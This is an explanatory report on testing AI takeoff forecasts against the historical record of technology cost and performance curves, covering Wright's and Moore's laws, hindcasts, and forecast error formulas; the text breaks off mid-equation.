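# Testing AI takeoff forecasts against the historical record of technology improvement

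## What is a takeoff forecast, and how can past technologies test it?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast is an estimate of how long this will take. An AI timeline is a forecast of when the period will begin, and forecasters often publish the two together. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, credits the classic definition of takeoff to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as the time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms imprecise. Ability at AI research is a narrower measure, and the case for a fast takeoff depends on it.

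That case rests on a feedback loop. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), automating the research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and their work would produce better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. If the loop is strong enough, years of progress would fit into months or less, which is known as an intelligence explosion.

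Nobody knows how strong the loop is. Cotra describes a "fast" view, on which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, and a "slow" view, on which the loop takes years because it also needs automated chip plants and factories. A third camp expects no takeoff because it thinks automation will speed research up only modestly, or just stop it from slowing down. All three views, or close variants of them, have current defenders. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task follows before 2028. Six weeks earlier, the technologist Ramez Naam calculated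 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve. One of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model controls whether AI's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time) grows at a steady percentage rate or at a rising one. The evaluation group METR points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter alone can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Automated coding comes before the takeoff itself, while measurements still constrain the curve a little. There are no measurements past the point where AI outdoes human researchers, so that part of the forecast depends entirely on the assumed equation.

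### Improvement curves and their axes

An improvement curve plots a technology's cost or performance against time, cumulative production or research effort. The choice of horizontal axis implies a theory of what drives progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the two best-known choices. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of spending or production. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Production here stands in for accumulated effort, since a firm learns more as it makes more.

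Historical data rarely separate Wright's law from Moore's law because the two give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate, a point that Nagy and colleagues trace to Devendra Sahal. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production. If Q grows over time t in proportion to e^(ht), then cost is proportional to e^(−wht), which is Moore's law.

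Plotting AI progress against time and plotting it against research effort may fit the past equally well, but the two methods give different forecasts when effort suddenly speeds up, as it would by a very large amount in a takeoff. A forecaster who extends the trend over time assumes that millions of extra artificial researchers would not change it. Extending the trend over effort instead predicts that progress would accelerate.

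### Four curves that start out alike

A curve's functional form is the type of equation that describes it. Four forms matter most for takeoff. In the equations below, x is the level of performance, which starts at 1, t is time in years, and g sets the pace of improvement.

| Form | Equation | Growth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = e^(gt) | Constant percentage rate, g |
| Power law | x = z^b, where z is the horizontal variable, set to 1 at the start | Each doubling of z multiplies x by 2^b |
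| Logistic S-curve | x = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−gt)) | Rate is g(1 − x/K), which falls to zero at the ceiling K |
| Hyperbola | x = (1 − agt)^(−1/a), with a > 0 | Rate is g·x^a, which rises with the level |

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A power law plotted against time slows down in percentage terms, because elapsed time itself takes longer and longer to double. A logistic curve is nearly exponential while x is far below the ceiling, but its percentage growth rate has halved by the time x reaches half the ceiling, and the curve then flattens. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and x becomes infinite at a finite time, t = 1/(ag). No real technology can do that, so a forecaster who uses a hyperbola should say where it breaks down.

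Suppose a performance index is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 4, and all four curves pass through those two points. Here the logistic has a ceiling of 20, the hyperbola has a = 1/3, and time in the power law starts ten years before the first observation.

| Year | Exponential | Power law | Logistic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
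| 3 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.2 | 10 | 187 |
| 20 | 32 | 9.6 | 14 | infinite since year 19.4 |

Over the first four years, the curves are never more than about 5% apart. Real data are far noisier. In the cost records assembled for *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the typical random shock to the price of a transistor is around 24% a year, so five annual observations would not be enough to distinguish the curves. Even in year 8, the exponential and the logistic differ by only 5%. In year 16, the forecasts range from 7 to 187.

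So a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as fitting a curve to historical points and then extending it. Its success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and a close fit is a poor guide to that choice. An in-sample test measures how closely a formula matches the data used to fit it, and a formula with more adjustable parameters can nearly always match that data more closely, partly by fitting chance variation. Nagy and colleagues had this problem with a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that combines Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted the past well but produced large, erratic errors on later years, so they dropped it from their comparison.

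An out-of-sample test checks a formula against data that were not used to fit it. Farmer and Lafond expect any simple equation for something as complicated as technological progress to be wrong in some respect, and they think out-of-sample tests matter most in such cases.

### A hindcast, step by step

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on historical data that was not used to fit it. Solar panels are a convenient example because their yearly prices go back to 1975. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists these prices in 2021 dollars per watt of capacity.

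A forecaster first chooses an origin date, say 2000, when solar panels cost $5.66 a watt, and uses no data from after it. The forecaster then chooses a form for the trend and a period to fit it to, here an exponential and the years from 1980 to 2000. The price in 1980 was $31.88 a watt, so the natural logarithm of the price fell from 3.46 to 1.73 over the period, an average of 0.0865 a year, which is a price fall of about 8.3% a year. (Averaging the yearly changes in the logarithm uses only the two end points, because the values in between cancel.) Extending the trend from the 2000 price gives forecasts of $2.38 for 2010 and $1.00 for 2020.

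The last step is to score the forecast against what happened, usually by the logarithmic error, ln(actual) − ln(forecast). This measures the miss as a ratio, so an error of 0.69 in either direction means a factor of two, whether the product costs $30 or a fraction of a cent. Researchers can therefore pool very different technologies in one test. Panels cost $2.15 in 2010, for an error of −0.10, so the trend forecast was within 11% after ten years. They cost $0.32 in 2020, for an error of −1.16, so after twenty years the forecast was more than three times the actual price.

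The choices made along the way matter a good deal, as two variants from the same origin show.

| Forecast made from 2000 | 2010 | Log error | 2020 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in time, fitted to 1980–2000 | $2.38 | −0.10 | $1.00 | −1.16 |
| Exponential in time, fitted to 1995–2000 | $3.28 | −0.42 | $1.90 | −1.79 |
| Power law in cumulative capacity, fitted to 1980–2000 | $1.60 | +0.30 | $0.58 | −0.62 |
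| Actual price | $2.15 | | $0.32 | |

The second row uses a five-year window, which is Farmer and Lafond's default because most of their series are short and a short window leaves more years to forecast. For solar panels, the window covers a period of slow improvement, and the forecast for 2020 is six times too high. The rule for choosing the window has to be set before seeing the results, because an analyst who tried several windows and reported the best would be using the outcome to choose the forecast.

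The third row is Wright's law, with the price falling about 22% for each doubling of installed capacity. It does worse than the long exponential in 2010 and better in 2020. But it uses the actual growth in installed capacity, 647-fold from 2000 to 2020, which nobody knew in 2000. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also uses actual production, to compare formulas on equal terms. A forecaster would have to predict production as well. For AI, the corresponding task is to predict research effort, which in a takeoff depends on how good the AI has become.

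A forecast for one technology from one origin date proves very little, and anyone who picks solar panels today already knows how they turned out. Farmer and Lafond therefore make forecasts from every possible origin year for 53 technologies, 8,212 in all. Forecasts for the same technology overlap, so there are far fewer than 8,212 independent trials. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. Their test shows how well a trend predicts once a technology is known to be improving. That is a reasonable comparison for AI, but the test doesn't measure how often a promising technology fails to improve.

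### Cost, performance and spread

People often confuse cost, performance and diffusion (how widely a technology has spread) when they read an improvement curve. For solar power, cost is the price of a watt of panel, performance is the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, and diffusion is the capacity installed around the world. Each can follow a different curve. Cost figures should also specify what they include. For example, the price series that Our World in Data documents in *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) covers the panel but not its installation.

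Confusing a technology's spread with its improvement does the most harm when people reason from S-curves. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their growth follows S-curves of remarkably similar shape. These curves measure adoption, which has to level off because a product eventually runs out of new adopters. Physics may also limit cost and performance, but they have no such built-in limit, so the flattening of telephone ownership is not evidence that AI capability will flatten. A new research programme at INET Oxford, an economics institute, accordingly treats the spread of AI tools and the improvement of their capabilities as separate subjects.

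Some performance measures level off only because of how researchers define them. In METR's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve because a share must stay between 0 and 1, while the underlying software efficiency keeps growing by orders of magnitude. A benchmark score that approaches 100% can also be misread as a sign that AI progress is slowing.

"Acceleration" is ambiguous because, as Tankwa (2026) warns in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed. According to Gapminder, the world added about 17,500 megawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and 191,000 in 2022, eleven times as much, yet the growth rate of total capacity fell from 77% to 22%. Superexponential growth, the kind that matters for a fast takeoff, requires the percentage rate to rise.

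Units also make comparison difficult, because the thing being counted can change. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor inside a modern chip is a different thing from the separate component of the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved enormously while their cost was still recorded in dollars per set. AI capability has no agreed unit, though time horizon is one attempt to provide one.

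With those cautions, the record of past technologies can help answer two questions about takeoff forecasts. The first is which formulas predicted well, and how large their errors were, on data not used to fit them. Hindcasts can answer much of this. The second is whether the record still applies when a technology helps to improve itself, and there is little data to test this. According to METR's note, testing its model on the years before 2026 would be ideal but is probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes automation and there was hardly any before 2025. Evidence on the second question has to come from earlier technologies whose improvement sped up and from the few measurements of AI research made since 2025.

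## Which formulas best predicted the progress of past technologies?

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues published what they describe as the first statistically rigorous comparison of formulas for technological progress. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, which ties cost to time alone. Most later tests have had similar results. But the reason the two laws performed so similarly also makes the historical record hard to use when effort suddenly speeds up, as it would in an AI takeoff.

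### Six formulas, 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures. This gave them annual records for 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with the longest covering 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. In the formulas below, y is that cost, t is the year, q is production during the year and Q is cumulative production. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c to past data.

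| Law | Formula | What drives cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = b + a·t | Time |
| Wright | log y = b + a·log Q | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | log y = b + a·log(Q − q) | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | log y = b + a·log q | Current production |
| Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen | log y = b + a·log q + c·log(Q − q) | Current and earlier production |
| Nordhaus | log y = b + a·t + c·log Q | Time and cumulative production |

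Goddard proposed that products get cheaper through economies of scale, so only current output matters. The last two formulas each combine two explanations and so need an extra constant.

The test was a hindcast. For each technology, Nagy and colleagues took every possible past year as a starting point, fitted the formulas to the years before it and forecast all the years after it. Pooling the errors took some care, because long forecasts miss by more than short ones, and forecasts for the same product from neighbouring years tend to miss in the same direction. They took the square root of the absolute logarithmic error, which grows roughly in a straight line with the length of the forecast, and fitted one model to all 37,745 values:

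√|error| = (α_law + α_tech) + (β_law + β_tech) × years ahead

The α terms set the initial error and the β terms set how fast it grows. Each law has its own α and β, with an adjustment for each technology. The model also treats errors from nearby years as correlated, so that one long series doesn't count as hundreds of independent trials.

The laws were about equally accurate. Their starting errors were between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. On this scale, which uses base-10 logarithms, a starting error of 0.17 and growth of 0.025 a year mean that a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. With the same starting error, the twenty-year factor is 2.6 for the law with the slowest error growth and 3.4 for the law with the fastest. Technologies differ far more, with the twenty-year factor running from about 1.2 to nearly 9 across the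 range of their adjustments to the growth term. Beer was among the easiest to predict. Knowing which technology is being forecast therefore helps much more than knowing which law is best.

The laws still differed somewhat in accuracy. Goddard's formula did significantly worse than the others at short range, which suggests that past output carries information that current output lacks. The Sinclair–Klepper–Cohen formula did worse at long range, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra constant. Moore's law also did worse than Wright's at long range, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The test somewhat favored Wright's law by supplying the true production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

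None of the six formulas has a ceiling or a growth rate that rises by itself, so the comparison can't show whether an exponential predicts better than an S-curve or a hyperbola. The later S-curve backtests by Wagenvoort and colleagues concern adoption, not cost. In the data of Nagy and colleagues, the same formulas describe both chips and beer, although chips improve much faster. A very fast rate of progress is therefore not in itself a sign that a technology follows a different kind of curve, contrary to what Bill Gates suggested when he remarked that exponential improvement "is rare" and that information technology had spoiled people.

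### Why Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied

Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979, long before anyone had measured it. Exponential growth in production turns Wright's law into Moore's, and it also turns Moore's law into Wright's. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, y = B·e^(−mt), and that cumulative production grows exponentially, Q = A·e^(ht). The second equation gives the date at which production reaches any given level:

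t = ln(Q/A) / h

Substituting this into the first equation removes time altogether:

y = B·(Q/A)^(−m/h)

This is Wright's law with an exponent w = m/h. The derivation does not require that people learn by making things. Even if costs fell for reasons unrelated to production, a plot of cost against cumulative production would still show a neat power law.

The data support Sahal's claim. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates all three quantities separately for 51 technologies. In this selection, the rates are annual changes in the natural logarithm.

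| Technology | Cost decline, m | Growth of cumulative production, h | m/h | Wright exponent, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew erratically. Battery production is currently growing more steadily. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, it grows 60% a year, and battery costs fall 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. Together these rates imply that costs fall about 20% a year, so a forecaster could predict them from either cumulative production or time, as long as production keeps growing at that pace.

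The two laws mostly give similar predictions even through booms and recessions, because one good or bad year changes cumulative production little. The total therefore grows fairly steadily over time. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for annual production but only 4 for cumulative production. In theory, cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as annual output in an industry that grows 10% a year.

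In a hindcast of the 51 technologies, again using the true production figures, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The advantage of Wright's law seemed to grow at the longest horizons, but few forecasts were that long. An earlier test by Alberth in 2008 had found Wright's law vastly better. Alberth used different data and measured forecast length in doublings of production rather than years, which may explain part of the disagreement.

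Some of the fitted exponents are hard to take literally. The estimate for isopropyl alcohol implies that its cost falls 69% with each doubling of cumulative production. But the data cover only nine years, during which cumulative production grew by about a fifth. At that rate, a doubling takes about 30 years. The exponent also reflects anything else that made the chemical cheaper during those nine years, including progress elsewhere in the economy.

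### Why a better fit made worse forecasts

If both time and production matter, the obvious solution is to put both in the formula, as Nordhaus's law does. Sahal's result explains why this fails. Suppose cost has fallen 5% a year while cumulative production grew 10% a year. Any pair of constants with a + 0.10c = −0.05 then fits the past perfectly. The table shows four such pairs and what each predicts for the next ten years if production growth doubles to 20% a year. (All the rates are logarithmic.)

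| Time constant, a | Production constant, c | Cost change a year in the past | Cost after ten years of faster production, as a share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | −5% | 61% |
| 0 | −0.5 | −5% | 37% |
| +0.05 | −1 | −5% | 22% |
| −0.15 | +1 | −5% | 165% |

The first row is Moore's law and the second is Wright's. The last row is absurd because it implies that producing more raises costs, but the historical data don't rule it out. Small random fluctuations in the data determine which pair fits best. The formula then fits those fluctuations slightly better than its rivals do, but makes wild forecasts as soon as production departs from its trend. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison because of this overfitting.

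In AI too, spending, computing power and research staff have all grown over time, so a regression on both time and effort can split the credit for progress between them almost arbitrarily. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead estimates how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from larger scale. It measures algorithmic progress by how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. This separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, but it still tracks algorithmic progress over time, and the effort spent on finding better algorithms grew over the same years.

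A takeoff forecast depends on the exponent on research effort, which is the number this kind of data estimates least precisely. If automation made cumulative research effort grow five times as fast, any error in that exponent would cause five times as large an error in each year's forecast. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases of irregular production to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Doing so requires an industry in which output rose sharply and then fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

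### The wartime experiment

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the build-up continued after that. Orders depended on the needs of the battlefield. In the words of an official review of army procurement in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory". As those needs eventually levelled off and then fell, production departed from exponential growth.

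This matters because ordinary data can make learning appear where there is none. In a civilian market, production may lower costs, but lower costs also bring in buyers and raise production. Nordhaus worked out what this does to the estimates. Let the true learning exponent be w, and let cost also fall at a rate s for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows at a rate d by itself, and a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%. If production grows steadily, a simple plot of cost against cumulative production has an exponent of

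(s + w·d) / (d + s·ε)

If w is zero, nobody learns anything from production. But with s and d both at 0.05 and ε at 1, the plot still gives an exponent of 0.5, which a forecaster would read as a 29% fall in cost for every doubling. When the buyer is an army that doesn't respond to price, ε is close to zero, so falling costs no longer increase production.

One example from the wartime data is Ford's M-20 armoured car, which went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 cars a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the working hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. This counts against Goddard's law, which would have predicted a rise in cost when output fell. In the larger samples, monthly output also made hardly any difference once Lafond and colleagues allowed for time and cumulative production.

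They used three datasets: 152 monthly series on labour hours, an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and price indices for army contracts. For each, they estimated how much of the fall in cost came from experience (cumulative production) and how much from a steady trend over time.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total decline due to time |
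|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to falling costs, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same result. If that were true elsewhere, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would make costs fall about one and a half times as fast. Under Wright's law alone, they would fall twice as fast, and under Moore's law, the rate wouldn't change.

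The labour data are the strongest of the three. In the contract prices, neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect when both are in the formula, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the army is allowed its own trend over time. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war. They tried many assumptions, and the share due to time rose above about 70% only under implausible ones. Results also varied widely between products. In an earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the armoured car.

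The finding is encouraging to those who expect extra effort to speed up AI progress, but wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while AI research largely consists of changing the design. The trend over time also reflects every cause the data don't measure, including research and ideas borrowed from other industries. If AI sped up research in general, some of that trend would presumably speed up too, so we can't safely assume that the "time" half is independent of extra effort.

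Even if effort drives progress, a forecaster has to decide whose effort to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines this choice for water electrolysis, which produces hydrogen from water. A forecaster can assume that all manufacturers learn from one another, or that each region and each design has to gain its own experience. These assumptions lead to materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. An AI forecaster would have to choose between counting one company's research and counting the whole field's.

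The exponent in Wright's law may also shift. *From Sputnik to Starship* describes space launch costs as following the law almost perfectly, but a statistical test in the same study suggests that each doubling has cut costs by more since about 2010. A forecast made in 2009 with the older exponent would have overestimated later costs, even with perfect knowledge of future launches.

### Experts against formulas

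Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared formulas with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies for which researchers had asked experts to estimate future costs, made forecasts from the same period with versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead.

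The formulas did better than the experts. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work by one of the research centres involved, reports that the formulas' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, and their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the formulas'.

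For five of the six technologies, both the experts and the formulas predicted higher costs for 2019 than actually occurred. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, and they don't show that formulas underestimate progress in general. Formulas fail when conditions change because all their inputs come from the past and don't reflect new policies. Widening the range of a forecast helps only up to a point.

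Experts did even worse at forecasting battery prices. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks, which collectively put battery prices at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024.

Experts do better when the question is closer to what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues asked specialists how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs tailoring to its site. They then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. They ran this check after the fact, on technologies whose success was already well known, so it is a weaker test than a real forecast.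 Still, it seems sensible to have experts describe the technology and to take the rate of cost decline from the historical record.

### Progress in performance, and progress before production

All the tests so far concern cost, while forecasts of AI takeoff are about what systems can do. The evidence on performance is thinner, and much of it consists of fitted trends that nobody has tested on later data.

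In 2006, Koh and Magee plotted six measures of information technology over many decades and judged all six trends to be roughly exponential. Five years later, in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy and colleagues reanalyzed the same trends using only the record holders at each date, with a more flexible formula and a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors. By their analysis, the doubling times had shrunk in all six, so growth was faster than exponential. The difference between exponential and faster growth hardly matters over a decade or two, but they concluded that Moore's law may perform considerably worse than Wright's over longer periods.

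A few studies have made real forecasts of performance. Tsai and colleagues describe one by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short test for a 44-year trend. Another study in the review used aircraft data and found that a Lotka–Volterra model, the kind ecologists use to describe species whose numbers affect one another, predicted more accurately than Moore's law or a logistic curve.

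The strongest challenge to Wright's law comes from technologies that improve before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015) found that such technologies improved substantially with very little cumulative production. Wright's law can't account for this, because it predicts no progress when cumulative production stands still. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) measured effort by patents instead of production. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, they found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. This favours Moore's law, but patents are a crude measure of effort, and a field can advance on ideas patented elsewhere.

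Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen offer a way to reconcile this with the success of Wright's law. At a large chemical producer, they found that cost followed cumulative production most closely for products that the firm had specifically researched. In their view, past production leads a firm to expect more production, so it funds research that lowers the product's cost. Cumulative production would then predict cost well without being the main cause of its decline. For AI, this suggests plotting progress against research effort, as economists have done for Moore's law, rather than against the number of models built or queries served.

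### Which technologies got into the data

Nagy and colleagues chose their 62 technologies according to what data were available, so the sample is not random. Each technology needed at least ten years of published figures, which excludes those that were abandoned sooner or that nobody tracked. Many of the series come from earlier studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to write about a product whose cost follows a curve. Early work suggested that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* says those early examples almost certainly reflect a biased sample. Many of the 51 series in that study cover chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and some of the 51 record prices, although costs would have been better.

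The data also don't measure improvements in quality. To qualify, a series had to keep the same functional unit throughout, but if a new model costs as much as the old one and works twice as well, the data show no progress. This is a smaller problem for wartime products, whose designs mostly stayed fixed. AI models are among the worst cases because each generation can do things that the previous one could not do at any price.

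The tests also overlap in authors and data. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) synthesises a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. Farmer, Lafond or both worked on the comparison of six laws, the study of 51 technologies and the wartime study, and the first two draw largely on the same database. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Magee's group at MIT, which used different measures and data, found the clearest exceptions to Wright's law.

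Fast-improving technologies are rare. Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate rates of improvement for 1,757 fields. More than 60% of these fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to the think tank ITIF (2020). Among the 51 technologies with both cost and production records, only four became cheaper by more than 20% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. DNA sequencing was a candidate for the same test but was left out because no production figures were available.

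## How large are the errors when an exponential trend is extrapolated?

After twenty years, an extrapolated trend may be off by 20% or by a factor of nine, depending on the technology. Farmer and Lafond estimate the likely error in advance, using only the length of a technology's record and how much its cost fluctuates from year to year. Their method also shows how uncertain an AI forecast should be even if capability grows exponentially.

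### Why shocks accumulate

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here y is log cost, μ is the yearly change and e_t is a random deviation from the line. Each deviation affects only its own year, so if a shortage pushes this year's price 20% above the line, a forecaster who trusts the line expects the price to be back on it next year. If the line is right, a forecast for twenty years ahead is as accurate as one for next year, which is hard to believe.

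Farmer and Lafond instead treat log cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year, cost changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n_t. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how volatile the technology is. After a shock that raises cost by 20%, the forecaster expects cost to keep falling at its usual rate, but from the higher level. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

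This is plausible because a better manufacturing process usually lowers cost permanently, and the next improvement starts from there. Some shocks, such as shortages, do fade, so neither equation is exactly true. Most of the cost records are too short to distinguish the two with standard statistical tests. But the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons, where a fixed line does badly because it ignores how far the latest cost already is from the line. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses yearly changes to test Wright's law because of a related problem. Regressing the level of cost on the level of cumulative production produced a warning sign of spurious correlation for about half the technologies.

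### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in log cost. Their average gives the drift and their standard deviation gives K. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the drift to the latest log cost. The expected squared error of this forecast, in logarithms, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks. Each future year adds a variance of K², so τ years add K²τ. The typical error from shocks is the square root of this variance, so it doubles when the forecast is four times as long.

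The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so over τ years the total error is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m. This equals the variance from accumulated shocks when τ equals m, and exceeds it when the forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past.

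The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) is needed because K is also an estimate. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5, adds 29% when m is 10 and hardly matters for long records.

### A worked example

In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM, the main memory of computers, has a drift of −0.45 a year, which means its price falls about 36% annually, and K = 0.38. Suppose a forecaster estimates these values from ten yearly changes and forecasts ten years ahead. The central forecast is a log change of −4.5, or a 90-fold fall in price. The typical log error is 0.38 × √(9/7 × (10 + 100/10)) ≈ 1.93.

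That is a factor of about seven either way. The price might fall only 13-fold, or more than 600-fold, and neither error would be unusually large. The table shows the same calculation for other records and horizons, with K fixed at 0.38.

| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 5.5 | 19 | 216 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 28 |
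| 20 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 36 (the full DRAM record) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

The bottom row is what remains when the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. More history can't reduce it.

Slower technologies have smaller errors. Black-and-white television sets had a drift of −0.07 and K = 0.08, so their cost is forecast to halve in ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. Across the 53 technologies, the volatility K rises almost linearly with the rate of improvement. The fit K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly log improvement) accounts for 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

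However, the televisions are no easier to forecast than the DRAM chips when the error is measured in years. The DRAM error of 1.93 equals 4.3 years of average progress, and the television error equals 5.8 years. Takeoff forecasts are mostly about dates, so years are often the more useful unit for the error.

### Putting 53 technologies on one curve

The formula predicts the spread of forecast errors, so testing it requires many forecasts, with the errors for memory chips and milk on the same scale. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the random walk model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon. This is Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fat tails when the record is short.

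The hindcasts used the usual five-year window (m = 5), and the analysis looked mainly at horizons of up to 20 years, which covered 6,391 of the 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size.

Farmer and Lafond's remedy was to let the shocks be autocorrelated, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year:

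y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

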